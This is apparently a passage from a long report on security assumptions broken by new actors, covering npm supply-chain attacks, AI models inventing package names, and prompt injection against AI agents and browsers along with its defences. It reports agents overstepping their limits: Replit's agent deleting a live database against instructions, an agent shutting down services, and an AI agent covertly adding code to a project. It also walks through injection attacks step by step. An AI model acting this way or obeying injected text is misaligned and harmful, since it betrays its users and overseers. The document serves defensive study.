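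Adam Shostack, who wrote a widely used textbook on threat modelling, reviewed the 2018 document in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday*. He was glad Google had published it, because outsiders could see the known limits of each defence and what the plan required of compiler and operating system developers. He wanted a diagram of how the browser's parts fit together and more links for readers who don't design browsers. The claim about clocks surprised him, and he noted that the developers of WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, seemed to think less precise timers were worthwhile. He also had a reservation about the document's rule that saved passwords should reach a page only after a deliberate gesture by the user. He thought this a decent compromise, but he had watched a lot of people tap and swipe just to see what would happen.

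## Package dependencies: when strangers' updates install themselves

A browser treats a website's script as a stranger's code and tries to confine it. Developers often give similar code far more freedom by installing it as a package, a bundle of reusable code that someone else has published. Suppose a developer writing an invoicing program for the accounting firm needs to handle dates. She finds a date package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and installs it with one command. The package uses other packages, which use others in turn, and the same command fetches all of these dependencies.

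Teams that reviewed their own code for security tended to assume that they had written and checked all the code in a project, although programs have long included libraries written by others. When a library came on a disk or a developer copied it into the project by hand, it changed only when someone on the team decided to replace it. But an npm package can allow any version of a dependency within a range, so a newly installed program may include code published that same day.

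### 79 packages and 39 maintainers

In *Small World with High Risks* (2019), Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues analysed npm's records up to April 2018, when the registry held 676,539 packages. The average package directly used 2.8 others, up from 1.3 in 2011. Those packages had dependencies of their own, so installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people who could publish new versions. JavaScript doesn't separate the rights of different packages, so each one had all the rights of the program that used it. Packages could also run scripts during installation with the developer's rights on the computer, and npm didn't systematically vet code before publication.

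Each of 391 maintainers could affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 maintainers together could reach over half of the registry. These figures overstate the likely damage, because a bad update spreads only to projects that accept it. But they leave out most of the tools developers use to write and test programs. In July 2018, an attacker used a maintainer's stolen credentials to release a version of one such tool, eslint-scope, that tried to send users' files to a remote server.

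The counts are old, and the nearest later figure is for Python. *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (2021), a study of Python's package registry, found that the 10,000 most popular packages each relied on an average of 49 maintainers in 2019, compared with about 20 for npm's most popular packages in 2018.

### Packages that disappear or change hands

left-pad is a few lines of code that lengthen a piece of text by adding characters to the start. Its author, Azer Koçulu, also had a package called kik, and in March 2016 npm decided that the messaging company Kik should have that name. Koçulu removed kik and 272 other packages from the registry, including left-pad. Within minutes, projects that used left-pad, many of them only indirectly, were producing hundreds of failures per minute.

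Their developers had assumed that a published package would stay available. By npm's account, another programmer published a working copy within ten minutes, but the failures continued because some packages specifically required version 0.0.3. npm restored the original from a backup two and a half hours after the trouble began, then made packages harder to remove. According to BTW Media, the 2016 rules let authors freely withdraw a package within 24 hours of publication, and authors generally have 72 hours now.

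The event-stream case exposed the assumption that a new maintainer is as honest as the last. According to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, a contributor called right9ctrl did useful work on this popular package until its author trusted them enough to hand it over. On 9 September 2018, the new maintainer added a dependency that contained malicious code. The code acted only inside Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, where it stole the keys to accounts with more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash.

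Testing event-stream in any other program would have shown nothing wrong. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* dates the first report to its security team to 26 November, 78 days later. Copay first said it had released no version containing the code, then confirmed it had released several. Zimmermann and colleagues counted 1,165 packages with at least as much reach, so an attacker could have found many equally useful targets. In a later post about changes of ownership, npm described a maintainer who had offered another package, koa-router, for sale. The package changed hands despite npm's objection, though npm knew of no malicious code in it.

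### Names and reputations

Many companies keep packages for internal use in a private registry and refer to them by name. In February 2021, security researcher Alex Birsan showed that a package's name doesn't reliably identify its source. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains that he published packages on public registries under the names of companies' internal ones, and some companies' systems installed his instead. The Daily Swig's *Novel supply chain attack detected in the wild* reported that the test reached more than 35 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal, and that somebody used the technique without permission within days. Willison (2021) noted that Birsan earned over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the flaw. A company that knows about the risk can protect itself by specifying which registry each internal name belongs to.

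The attack on xz Utils, a set of compression tools found in most Linux systems, took more than two years to prepare. An account called Jia Tan began sending useful changes in 2021, when the project's only maintainer was struggling to keep up, and eventually gained the right to publish releases. Two releases in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that could have let the attacker run commands on some Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to xz. He disclosed the backdoor on 29 March, before most stable versions of Linux had adopted the new releases.

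The xz project had treated long service as proof of good faith, which was partly reasonable because few attackers would do two years of unpaid maintenance. But an employer who suspects an insider can check a personnel file, consult a manager and stop a salary, while the xz project had only a name and an email address. Reviewing the public source code would not have been enough to expose the backdoor, because a piece that activated it was only in the release files. Maintainers now also have to judge contributions from programs, such as the AI agent that tried to covertly add code to an open-source project in July 2026.

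### Updates that spread themselves

Birsan and the event-stream attacker had to choose their targets, but Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared on npm in September 2025, found new ones automatically. It stole credentials from developers who installed an infected package, then used them to infect packages those developers maintained. Developers could spread the worm without knowing it, and users could no longer assume that an update published with a maintainer's credentials came from the maintainer.

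More waves followed. Patch Day Alert, a security news site, counted 1,092 infected versions in November 2025, by which time the worm could also destroy data. In May 2026, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular collection of web development tools, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

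A variant called ChainDrop began to spread on 4 August from the account of a maintainer of keyv, a data storage library. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported that it had infected more than 430 packages. The two billion figure measures the packages' popularity and is a poor guide to how many people installed an infected version. Microsoft found that the worm could also add files to a project that would restart the worm when a developer later used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, or the code editor Visual Studio Code. Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep told Muncaster that the attack used the previous year's methods, which evidently still worked after nearly a year of warnings.

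### Repairs

A lockfile records the exact version of every dependency, and the package manager keeps installing those versions until a developer updates the file. The developer of the invoicing program can therefore be fairly sure that Tuesday's code is the same as Monday's. Zimmermann and colleagues pointed out that a lockfile also holds back security fixes, so developers have to choose between stability and being up to date. A lockfile doesn't protect against a malicious update that a developer accepts. It also would not have helped left-pad's users, because it lists packages without keeping copies. Without a checksum, a lockfile entry can't show whether a package's contents have changed, and Nesbitt (2026) reported in *Package Manager Trends* that pnpm, a popular alternative to npm's own installer, had only recently begun to reject such entries.

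Registries have also tried to tie each release to a verified build. With trusted publishing, a project's build service proves its identity to the registry and receives short-lived permission to publish, so there is no long-lived credential for a worm to steal. The registry can attach provenance, a signed record of the source repository and the build process that produced the package. This makes it harder to add code to a release without also putting it in the public source, as the xz attacker did.

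However, all 84 malicious TanStack versions had valid provenance. SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the standard for these records, said they had not protected anyone. The attackers had run their code inside TanStack's own build and taken its permission to publish, so the records correctly named the repository and the build process. Some ChainDrop packages also had valid provenance, because the attackers had added their files to the project's main source code and then made a normal release. Microsoft found that many other ChainDrop packages matched no change in the public source, which users might have noticed by comparing the two.

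GitHub, which owns npm, introduced staged publishing in May 2026. A person has to approve each release with a second login factor before it becomes public, which should stop a worm that has stolen only a publishing credential. But projects have to opt in, and right9ctrl or Jia Tan could have approved their own releases. Automated publishing tokens that skip the second factor are also still in use, though GitHub expects to stop them from publishing directly around January 2027 (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026).

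Another fix is to stop packages from running scripts when a developer installs them. npm made this the default in version 12, on 8 July 2026, 18 months after pnpm, according to registry dates collected by Robert. GitHub reasoned that worms used these scripts to spread quickly, before anyone ran the package. But on 14 July, Microsoft (2026) identified an attack on the AsyncAPI packages in which the malicious code ran when a program loaded them. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) describes a September worm that infected both npm and PyPI, the Python registry, and also became active only when somebody ran the code.

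Waiting periods are the simplest fix. The package manager ignores any version newer than a set age, to give people time to detect malware. pnpm has waited 24 hours by default since April 2026. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited three days since the summer, except for security fixes. npm has offered the setting since February but leaves it off by default. Nesbitt mentions a company that discovered after an attack that an old version of pnpm had been ignoring the setting. Current versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error if they don't recognise a setting.

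Waiting a few days before installing updates would probably have blocked much of the TanStack attack, which was noisy and affected a well-known project. It would not have stopped the event-stream attack, which went unreported for 78 days. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that had published eight malicious packages since August 2023.

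Waiting also works only if somebody examines new packages before everyone else installs them. Security companies do much of this work, and npm itself began scanning packages at publication in July 2026. But *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September the security company Aikido found four new releases that npm's scanning had missed, although they contained a version of the worm that researchers had already documented.

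### Packages that don't exist

Attackers have long registered misspelled package names to exploit developers' typing mistakes. AI coding models create a similar opening by recommending packages that don't exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2025) tested 16 models on requests for Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models didn't exist. The models invented 205,474 different names.

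Many of these names were predictable. When the researchers repeated requests that had produced an invented package, 43% of the invented names came back in all ten repetitions. An attacker could therefore collect names that popular models often invent and register them in advance, as *PackMonitor* (2026) warns. Checking that a package exists would then no longer help, because the attacker's package would exist. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) allows for this by counting a package as invented if it first appeared after the model's training data ended. A waiting period would give some protection against newly registered names, but an attacker could register a name and wait for the period to end before using it.

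Most of the models that Spracklen and colleagues tested are now obsolete. A newer study, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), found that eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended. Letting the models look up relevant information first reduced this to 11.5%. The original rate would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted modules that come with Python as invented packages. These figures are weak evidence about the strongest current models, and neither study measured how often people install what a model recommends. A developer who doesn't recognise a package's name may look it up, but an agent with permission to install packages may install one before anyone has seen its name.

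### Comparing the three histories

The table counts years from the publication of the Needham–Schroeder protocol in 1978, the arrival of programs in web pages in 1995 and the launch of npm in 2010.

| | Assumption | New actor | Years until public demonstration | Years until a default repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Registered users are honest | A registered user who attacks | 17 (Lowe's attack, 1995) | No general default; Lowe published a repair for the protocol with the attack |
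| Browser scripts | Requests from inside a network come from people who belong there | A program in a web page | 1 (DNS rebinding, 1996) | 25 for forged requests (Chrome's cookie change, 2020); 30 for local networks (Chrome's prompt, 2025) |
| Packages | A project's code is what its team wrote and reviewed | A dependency's maintainer, or anyone with the maintainer's credentials | 6 for disappearance (left-pad, 2016); 8 for malicious code (eslint-scope, 2018) | 15 in pnpm (2025) and 16 in npm (2026), for install scripts only |

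These cases show that a system can become unsafe when a new kind of actor arrives, even if nobody changes the system, and that decades can pass between the public demonstration of a flaw and a fix that is on by default. They can't show how often this happens, because all three are well-known failures. Threat models that still worked when a new actor arrived would have attracted much less attention.

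The numbers depend on debatable choices. Perl programmers had a public package archive in 1995, and starting there would add 15 years to the last row. The first row starts with Needham and Schroeder's protocol because nobody knows when dishonest users first registered on networks like theirs. The new defaults are also only a partial repair, as the AsyncAPI attack showed within a week of npm 12's release.

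The reasons for the delays are therefore more informative than the average of the last column, which would be a poor forecast for AI agents. Blocking install scripts broke packages that used them legitimately, so many outside developers had to adapt. The local network prompt also required this, but site isolation did not.

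## Text that an agent can mistake for an order

Installing a package has always meant running somebody else's code, but reading a document seemed safe. The accounting firm's payroll clerk opens emails and invoices from strangers all day. A forged invoice might fool the clerk, but the file can't open the payroll folder by itself, and a clerk who gets an email asking for everyone's salary will probably ask why. Mail servers therefore accept messages from almost anyone, and access lists control who may open a document without checking it for instructions to the reader.

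An AI agent that reads the same email may follow the instructions in it. The agent has the clerk's access to the payroll but no reliable way to tell the clerk's request from a stranger's.

### Why the database repair doesn't carry over

Software has confused data with instructions before. Suppose the firm's website lets clients search for their invoices by pasting whatever they type into a command in SQL, the language most databases use. In an SQL injection attack, someone types text that the database reads as part of the command, and may get back every client's records. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, these attacks began in the 1990s and peaked around 2010. After a decade of breaches, better defaults made them rare on websites.

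The main fix is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a fixed command with a gap in it, and sends the client's text separately to fill the gap. The database parses the command before filling the gap, so it treats anything the client types only as a search term.

SQL injection has a complete fix because a database can handle commands and data differently. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the document as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts what should come next. Developers can label the document as data and train the model to ignore instructions in it. But the label is only more text in the same sequence, and the training makes mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy",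 after the confused deputies that request forgery exploits.

The weakness is also hard to separate from what makes these models useful. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an insecure feature rather than a bug, because an agent has to follow instructions in ordinary language and only the context shows which ones it should follow. For example, the clerk should treat "Please pay this by Friday" as an order when it comes from a manager, but usually as information about an invoice when it comes from a supplier.

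Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, goes further and says that nobody can block these attacks as a class without "new fundamental science". He is arguing about guarantees rather than success rates, which vary a great deal between models.

### An email agent, step by step

The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that manages a user's email. With an everyday request added, the attack goes like this:

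1. A stranger sends the user an email that contains hidden instructions. The mail server accepts it, as it accepts most email.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise the new messages.
3. The agent reads the stranger's email with the rest, and the model takes the hidden text for part of its task.
4. The agent searches the inbox for sensitive messages. The mail system allows this because the user gave the agent access.
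5. The agent forwards those messages to the stranger. To the mail system, this looks like a logged-in user sending an email.

Every check in this sequence works as designed. The stranger has no right to read the inbox, but the system checks only the agent's permissions, and the agent is allowed to read it.

The theft requires an agent that can reach private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three properties stops this attack. An agent that reads email only from trusted senders would never see the instructions, one with access to just a few folders would have less to steal, and one that can write only to approved recipients couldn't send the data to the attacker. The Forum mentions a proposal to forbid any agent from having all three properties at once,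 but warns that such limits make agents less useful. For instance, an accounting firm's agent that reads email only from trusted senders would miss messages from most new clients.

The three-property rule, as the Forum describes it, also covers only theft. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack in which a marketing email contains instructions for the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline even though no data leaves the inbox.

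David C repeats a stricter rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text keeps only the rights that person would have. An agent reading a stranger's email could not then search the inbox or mark anything as read. This would prevent both attacks, but the agent would need a way to regain its rights before doing anything else for the user.

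### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, had all three properties. In January 2025, the security company Aim told Microsoft that an attacker could steal internal information through Copilot by emailing an employee, who wouldn't have to click on anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak. Copilot's protections were meant to ensure that users could reach only their own files, but they wouldn't have stopped this attack, because Copilot would have been working for a user who was allowed to see the information.

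Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explained that the information could leak through the address of a link, and said that a dozen other products had previously had similar flaws. An agent may therefore be able to communicate with outsiders even without a tool for sending messages, which makes the third property easy to overlook.

Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). It first attempted a fix in April, then found related problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, called this a very long time for such a flaw and said it took that long partly because the problem was new and Microsoft's teams had to learn about it first. He said Microsoft had tried to block this kind of attack at several points and that a lasting fix would need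 a clearer separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical but said that no customers had been affected, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) also lists no exploitation, although that assessment was made three days after the disclosure. EchoLeak is good evidence that the attack was possible in a widely used product, but there is no evidence that anyone lost data to it.

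### Browsers that act for their users

The same-origin policy stops a script on a recipe site from reading a user's bank page, but the user can still read the balance in one tab and type it into another. The agent in an AI browser can do much the same, since it reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf while the user is logged in.

*Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, 2025) demonstrates an attack on Comet, an AI browser from Perplexity. An attacker hides instructions in a Reddit comment, and a user asks Comet to summarise the discussion. Following the hidden instructions, Comet's agent collects the user's email address and a one-time login code from their email account, then posts both as a reply for the attacker to read. The attacker doesn't need to own a website or run any script.

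Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent. They reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity released an incomplete fix two days later. A second fix seemed to work on 13 August, so Brave published its findings a week later. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully solved the problem. In October, Chaikin and Sahib described another flaw in Comet and one in a browser called Fellou in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, and they later added one in Opera Neon. They concluded that the problem affected AI browsers as a category.

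*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a plan to extend site isolation to Chrome's agent. For each task, the browser keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. If the clerk asks the agent to order printer ink, the supplier's site would be on the second list and the bank's on neither. The component that approves sites never receives the content of web pages, so a malicious page can't directly influence it to add the bank. A separate model checks each action against the user's request, and the agent asks the user to confirm before it makes a purchase or visits a banking site. Google started with a simpler version that kept only the second list.

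OpenAI concentrated on making the model harder to fool. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a second AI model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser, and used such attacks to retrain the agent. In one test, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

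Google and OpenAI published these accounts in December 2025. A few weeks later, Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven AI browsers, including Chrome and Atlas. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026) reports that they stole data from another site through Atlas. They didn't complete the theft in Chrome, Comet or Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, but found that the agent had enough access for it to work if a prompt injection succeeded. They write that the same-origin policy in such browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

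Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that Roesner and Kohlbrenner called thoughtful. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack, and Anthropic hadn't replied when they published. The safest browsers in their tests gave the agent limited information about a page in a fixed format, which also limited what the agent could do.

### Agents that check untrusted code

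An AI browser doesn't have to visit a malicious page, but an agent that checks code for security problems has to read suspicious material. In a 2026 study for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf had agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI check open-source code. They showed that instructions planted in the code could make an agent run an attacker's commands on the user's computer, and that the products' existing safeguards didn't prevent it.

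A developer who asks an agent to check a package for malicious code before she installs it may give the package's author the access she was trying to prevent. She can't solve this by keeping untrusted content away from the agent, because the agent has to read the package to check it.

AI Now concluded that organisations shouldn't use such agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It also doubted that human approval would help much, since people in a hurry tend to approve whatever they are shown. But one demonstration can't show how often the attack would succeed, and there is a stronger case for keeping these agents off computers that hold anything valuable than for not using them at all. In a sandbox with no passwords and no network connection, a hijacked agent would have little to steal and no way to send it out. It could still report that dangerous code was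 safe, so the developer shouldn't rely on its verdict alone.

Researchers keep finding the same weakness. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reported that four teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

### How often attacks succeed

Bazinska and colleagues developed the b3 benchmark at the security company Lakera, with the UK AI Security Institute, to compare the models inside agents. They designed ten agents, such as a coding assistant, and tested each at the moment when hostile text reaches the model. Each agent had three versions: one with basic instructions, one with stricter instructions and one in which the model also judged whether it was under attack.

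The researchers collected attacks by turning the agents into an online game and recruiting 947 players. They gathered 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded, and kept 210 of the strongest. They then tested 34 models, running 21 attacks five times each on every version of every agent, for a total of 3,150 trials per model. A model's score is its average result, from 0 if the attacks achieved nothing to 1 if they all succeeded completely.

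Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, did best. Within a family, larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones. Letting a model reason before answering usually helped, except with the smallest models. More capable models tended to be safer, but the two most capable ranked only 8th and 14th.

The ranking is probably more useful than the scores, which depend heavily on the attacks. The 210 attacks that the researchers kept averaged 0.56 across the models, while those they released publicly averaged 0.18. The researchers chose the 210 because they worked well against seven particular models. Claude Haiku 4.5 wasn't one of those models, so it may have benefited because nobody had designed the attacks for it. b3 also doesn't measure usefulness, so a model could score well by ignoring instructions it should have followed.

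Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users would have had trouble noticing, because they usually see only the final reply, and the full logs are long and complicated.

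Participants could see the conversation before their text arrived and knew exactly which action they had to get the agent to take. Real attackers usually know less, so the researchers regard their figures as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack. But the figures are per attempt, and attacks kept succeeding at a steady rate throughout the competition. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker would succeed about once in 200 attempts, and sending 200 emails costs very little.

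All these models have newer successors, which may score well on well-known tests only because the attacks are out of date. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a study from November, ran a recent model on a selection of existing test cases, and none of the attacks succeeded, even without a defence. On new cases that the researchers had written, 17.5% of the attacks succeeded.

### Putting the rules outside the model

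In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published a design called CaMeL. It limits what can happen if hostile text fools a model, so it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

Suppose the clerk asks an agent to find the total on a supplier's latest invoice and email it to the firm's manager. One model is given the clerk's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, to find the invoice, get the total and send it to the manager. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the total. An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no AI, runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against fixed rules, such as who may receive information from the firm's files.

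An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program before the second model saw the invoice. The instruction could still make the second model return the wrong total, which the manager might then receive, but the payroll would stay where it was. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which can allow or block email in general. If the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still send out sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow or block each message based on where its contents came from.

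The drawback is that the first model has to write its program without seeing the data the program will handle. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out the format, but CaMeL's first model can't. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, found that developers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance. The paper describes this as a modest job that developers do only once for each set of tools.

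In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) measured how CaMeL and several rival designs affect task completion and computing use. They ran the designs with 15 open models on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Each design faced 13,935 attacks. The last column shows the average number of tokens an agent used per run.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack | Tokens per run |
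|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but agents using it completed less than half as many tasks and used more than three times as many tokens. Much of the loss came from programs that didn't run, which made up as many as 68% of runs with one model. Thirteen of the 15 models were small, and in one family the share of failed programs fell from 22.9% in the smallest model to 3.3% in a larger one, so the strongest commercial models would probably lose less. However, *The Devil is in the Context* also measured CaMeL's usefulness at only 27.5%, and found that it let through 2.5% of the new attacks.

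CaMeL also needed more computing in other tests, though the amount depended on the task. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on a typical AgentDojo task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted it for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Output tokens rose about 35-fold on a set of 17 tasks, but the whole set still cost only $5.40.

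Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT did worse on security because they have the agent's own model write the permissions or the plan that software then enforces. If the model writes too broad a permission, the software lets the attack through. CapLite, which Xu and colleagues designed, takes its rules from the tool descriptions instead. It allows an action only if the user's request names the person or thing the action will affect. If the clerk asks an agent to pay the account shown on an invoice, CapLite has to stop and ask, because the account number isn't in the request. CapLite also controls only where a message goes, not what it says.

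### Filtering hostile text

A company that can't accept so large a loss of usefulness can leave the agent's design alone and try to filter out hostile text. Some filters are separate models that scan what the agent reads, and some rewrite the text before the agent sees it. The best can do this with little loss of usefulness. In *The Devil is in the Context*, a filter called PromptArmor reduced successful attacks from 17.5% to 7.5% and kept usefulness at 90%. Another filter, based on the DeBERTa model, reduced attacks by the same amount, but usefulness was only 40%. With a third defence, MELON, 20% of attacks succeeded, slightly more than with no defence. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about forty test cases, so the difference between 17.5% and 20% could be a single attack.

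A defence that works with one model may do nothing for another. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested attacks disguised as ordinary professional writing, and found that a defence that halved the attacks' success against Claude Haiku might not help Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Rewriting documents before the agent read them worked better than the researchers' setup of Llama Guard 4, a model made for filtering. No defence of this kind removed the risk in financial documents.

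Defences' reported success rates also tend to be optimistic, because designers can test only against attacks they have thought of. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted their methods easily got past some defences for which no successful attacks had been reported. David C is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection. But he thinks monitoring can help, because attackers usually need several tries and their failed attempts may show up in the logs.

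*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found no type of defence that was strong in every respect. Better protection consistently took more time and tokens. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining fixed limits that no text can override with filters that catch some of what the limits allow.

How much a firm can rely on filters depends on how much harm a missed attack could do. If one attack in twenty gets through to an agent that only summarises newsletters, the result is a bad summary. Accepting the same failure rate would be reckless for an agent that can open the payroll folder, and David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool in such cases. The firm could still use an agent to read strangers' invoices if that agent could not open the payroll folder.

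## Accounts and permissions made for one person

It is hard to keep an agent out of the payroll folder because the agent often has no account of its own. At the accounting firm, the agent uses the account of the payroll clerk, who has to open the payroll every month.

Account systems are built on the assumption that an account's owner intended everything the account does. The server checks a password once at login, then treats every request in that session as the owner's intention. An access token, a string of characters that lets a program use an account without the password, extends the same trust to software. After the owner approves a calendar app once, the mail service may accept the app's requests for months. A manager makes the same assumption when asking an account's owner to explain an entry in the audit log.

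The assumption that only one person acts through each account was never quite true, because people have always shared passwords and left laptops unlocked. It was close enough while programs running with a clerk's permissions did only a few fixed things. A calendar app, for example, read appointments and had no code that could reorganise the client files. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, so it could use the same clerk's permissions to reorganise those files.

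Suppose the log shows that the clerk's account deleted three hundred client files at two in the morning. The clerk may have deleted them, or asked the agent to tidy the folder and it deleted too much, or a prompt injection in a supplier's email may have caused the agent to delete them. The log entry could look the same in every case. The firm might therefore fire an honest clerk, and it can't easily disprove a dishonest clerk's claim that the agent was responsible.

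The clerk's rights are also far too broad for the agent's task. The firm followed least privilege when it set up the account, but it granted the rights needed for the clerk's whole job, and filing one invoice takes only a small part of them. The other rights did little harm when only the clerk held them, because the clerk had no reason to open the payroll while filing an invoice.

### The confused deputy

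A program can misuse its rights even if its code has no obvious fault. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the standard example, a story he calls nearly true, from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file where the compiler would write debugging notes. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write in the directory that held the statistics file. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging notes there. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the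 billing records.

The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew its authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. The code that wrote the debugging notes was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Hardy claims that capability systems performed excellently but gives no figures, and he worked for a company that had built one.

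At the accounting firm, the agent corresponds to the compiler, the payroll to the billing file, and the clerk's login to the extra permission. The customer who typed the file name corresponds to a stranger who writes an email. The stranger is better placed than the customer was, because he doesn't need an account.

Tymshare's switching command would not help the firm much. The compiler's programmers knew which file was for statistics and which was for the customer, so they could have chosen the right authority for each. But a model that mistakes a stranger's instruction for the clerk's will also choose the clerk's authority. Capabilities would work better. If the clerk gives the agent a reference to one invoice folder and nothing else, the agent cannot open the payroll even if an email mentions it. The agent could still alter an invoice, and someone has to decide before each task what to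 hand over.

### Commands that assume a pause

An agent can also cause a loss when nobody is trying to fool it. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it to make no changes. His instruction was only text in the model's input, so it could not block the deletion. The database enforced permissions, and the agent had permission to delete. Companies give developers that permission because they assume a developer will think before deleting a working business's records.

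*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar accident in a test. OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that takes requests through chat apps and can run commands on its user's computer. Given a basic request to diagnose a security matter, it changed the firewall and shut down services without authorisation, until nobody could reach the system. Each step was a defensible response to the one before. This single demonstration can't show how often such accidents happen.

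A human administrator might make the same mistake, but would probably feel some dread before restarting a service that other people were using. Much software relies on that feeling. The command that deletes a whole folder is often about as short as the one that deletes a single file, and the folder's main protection is that a person takes a second or two to reread the line. A company can replace that pause with protections that work regardless of what the agent or its user intended, such as having the agent work on a copy of the database or keeping deleted files for thirty days.

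### What four open-source agents lacked

Operating systems dealt with careless and hostile users decades ago by enforcing limits in a layer that users can't change. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) checks whether agents do the same. It treats the language model as the untrusted user and the software around it as the operating system, which should enforce those limits whatever the model outputs.

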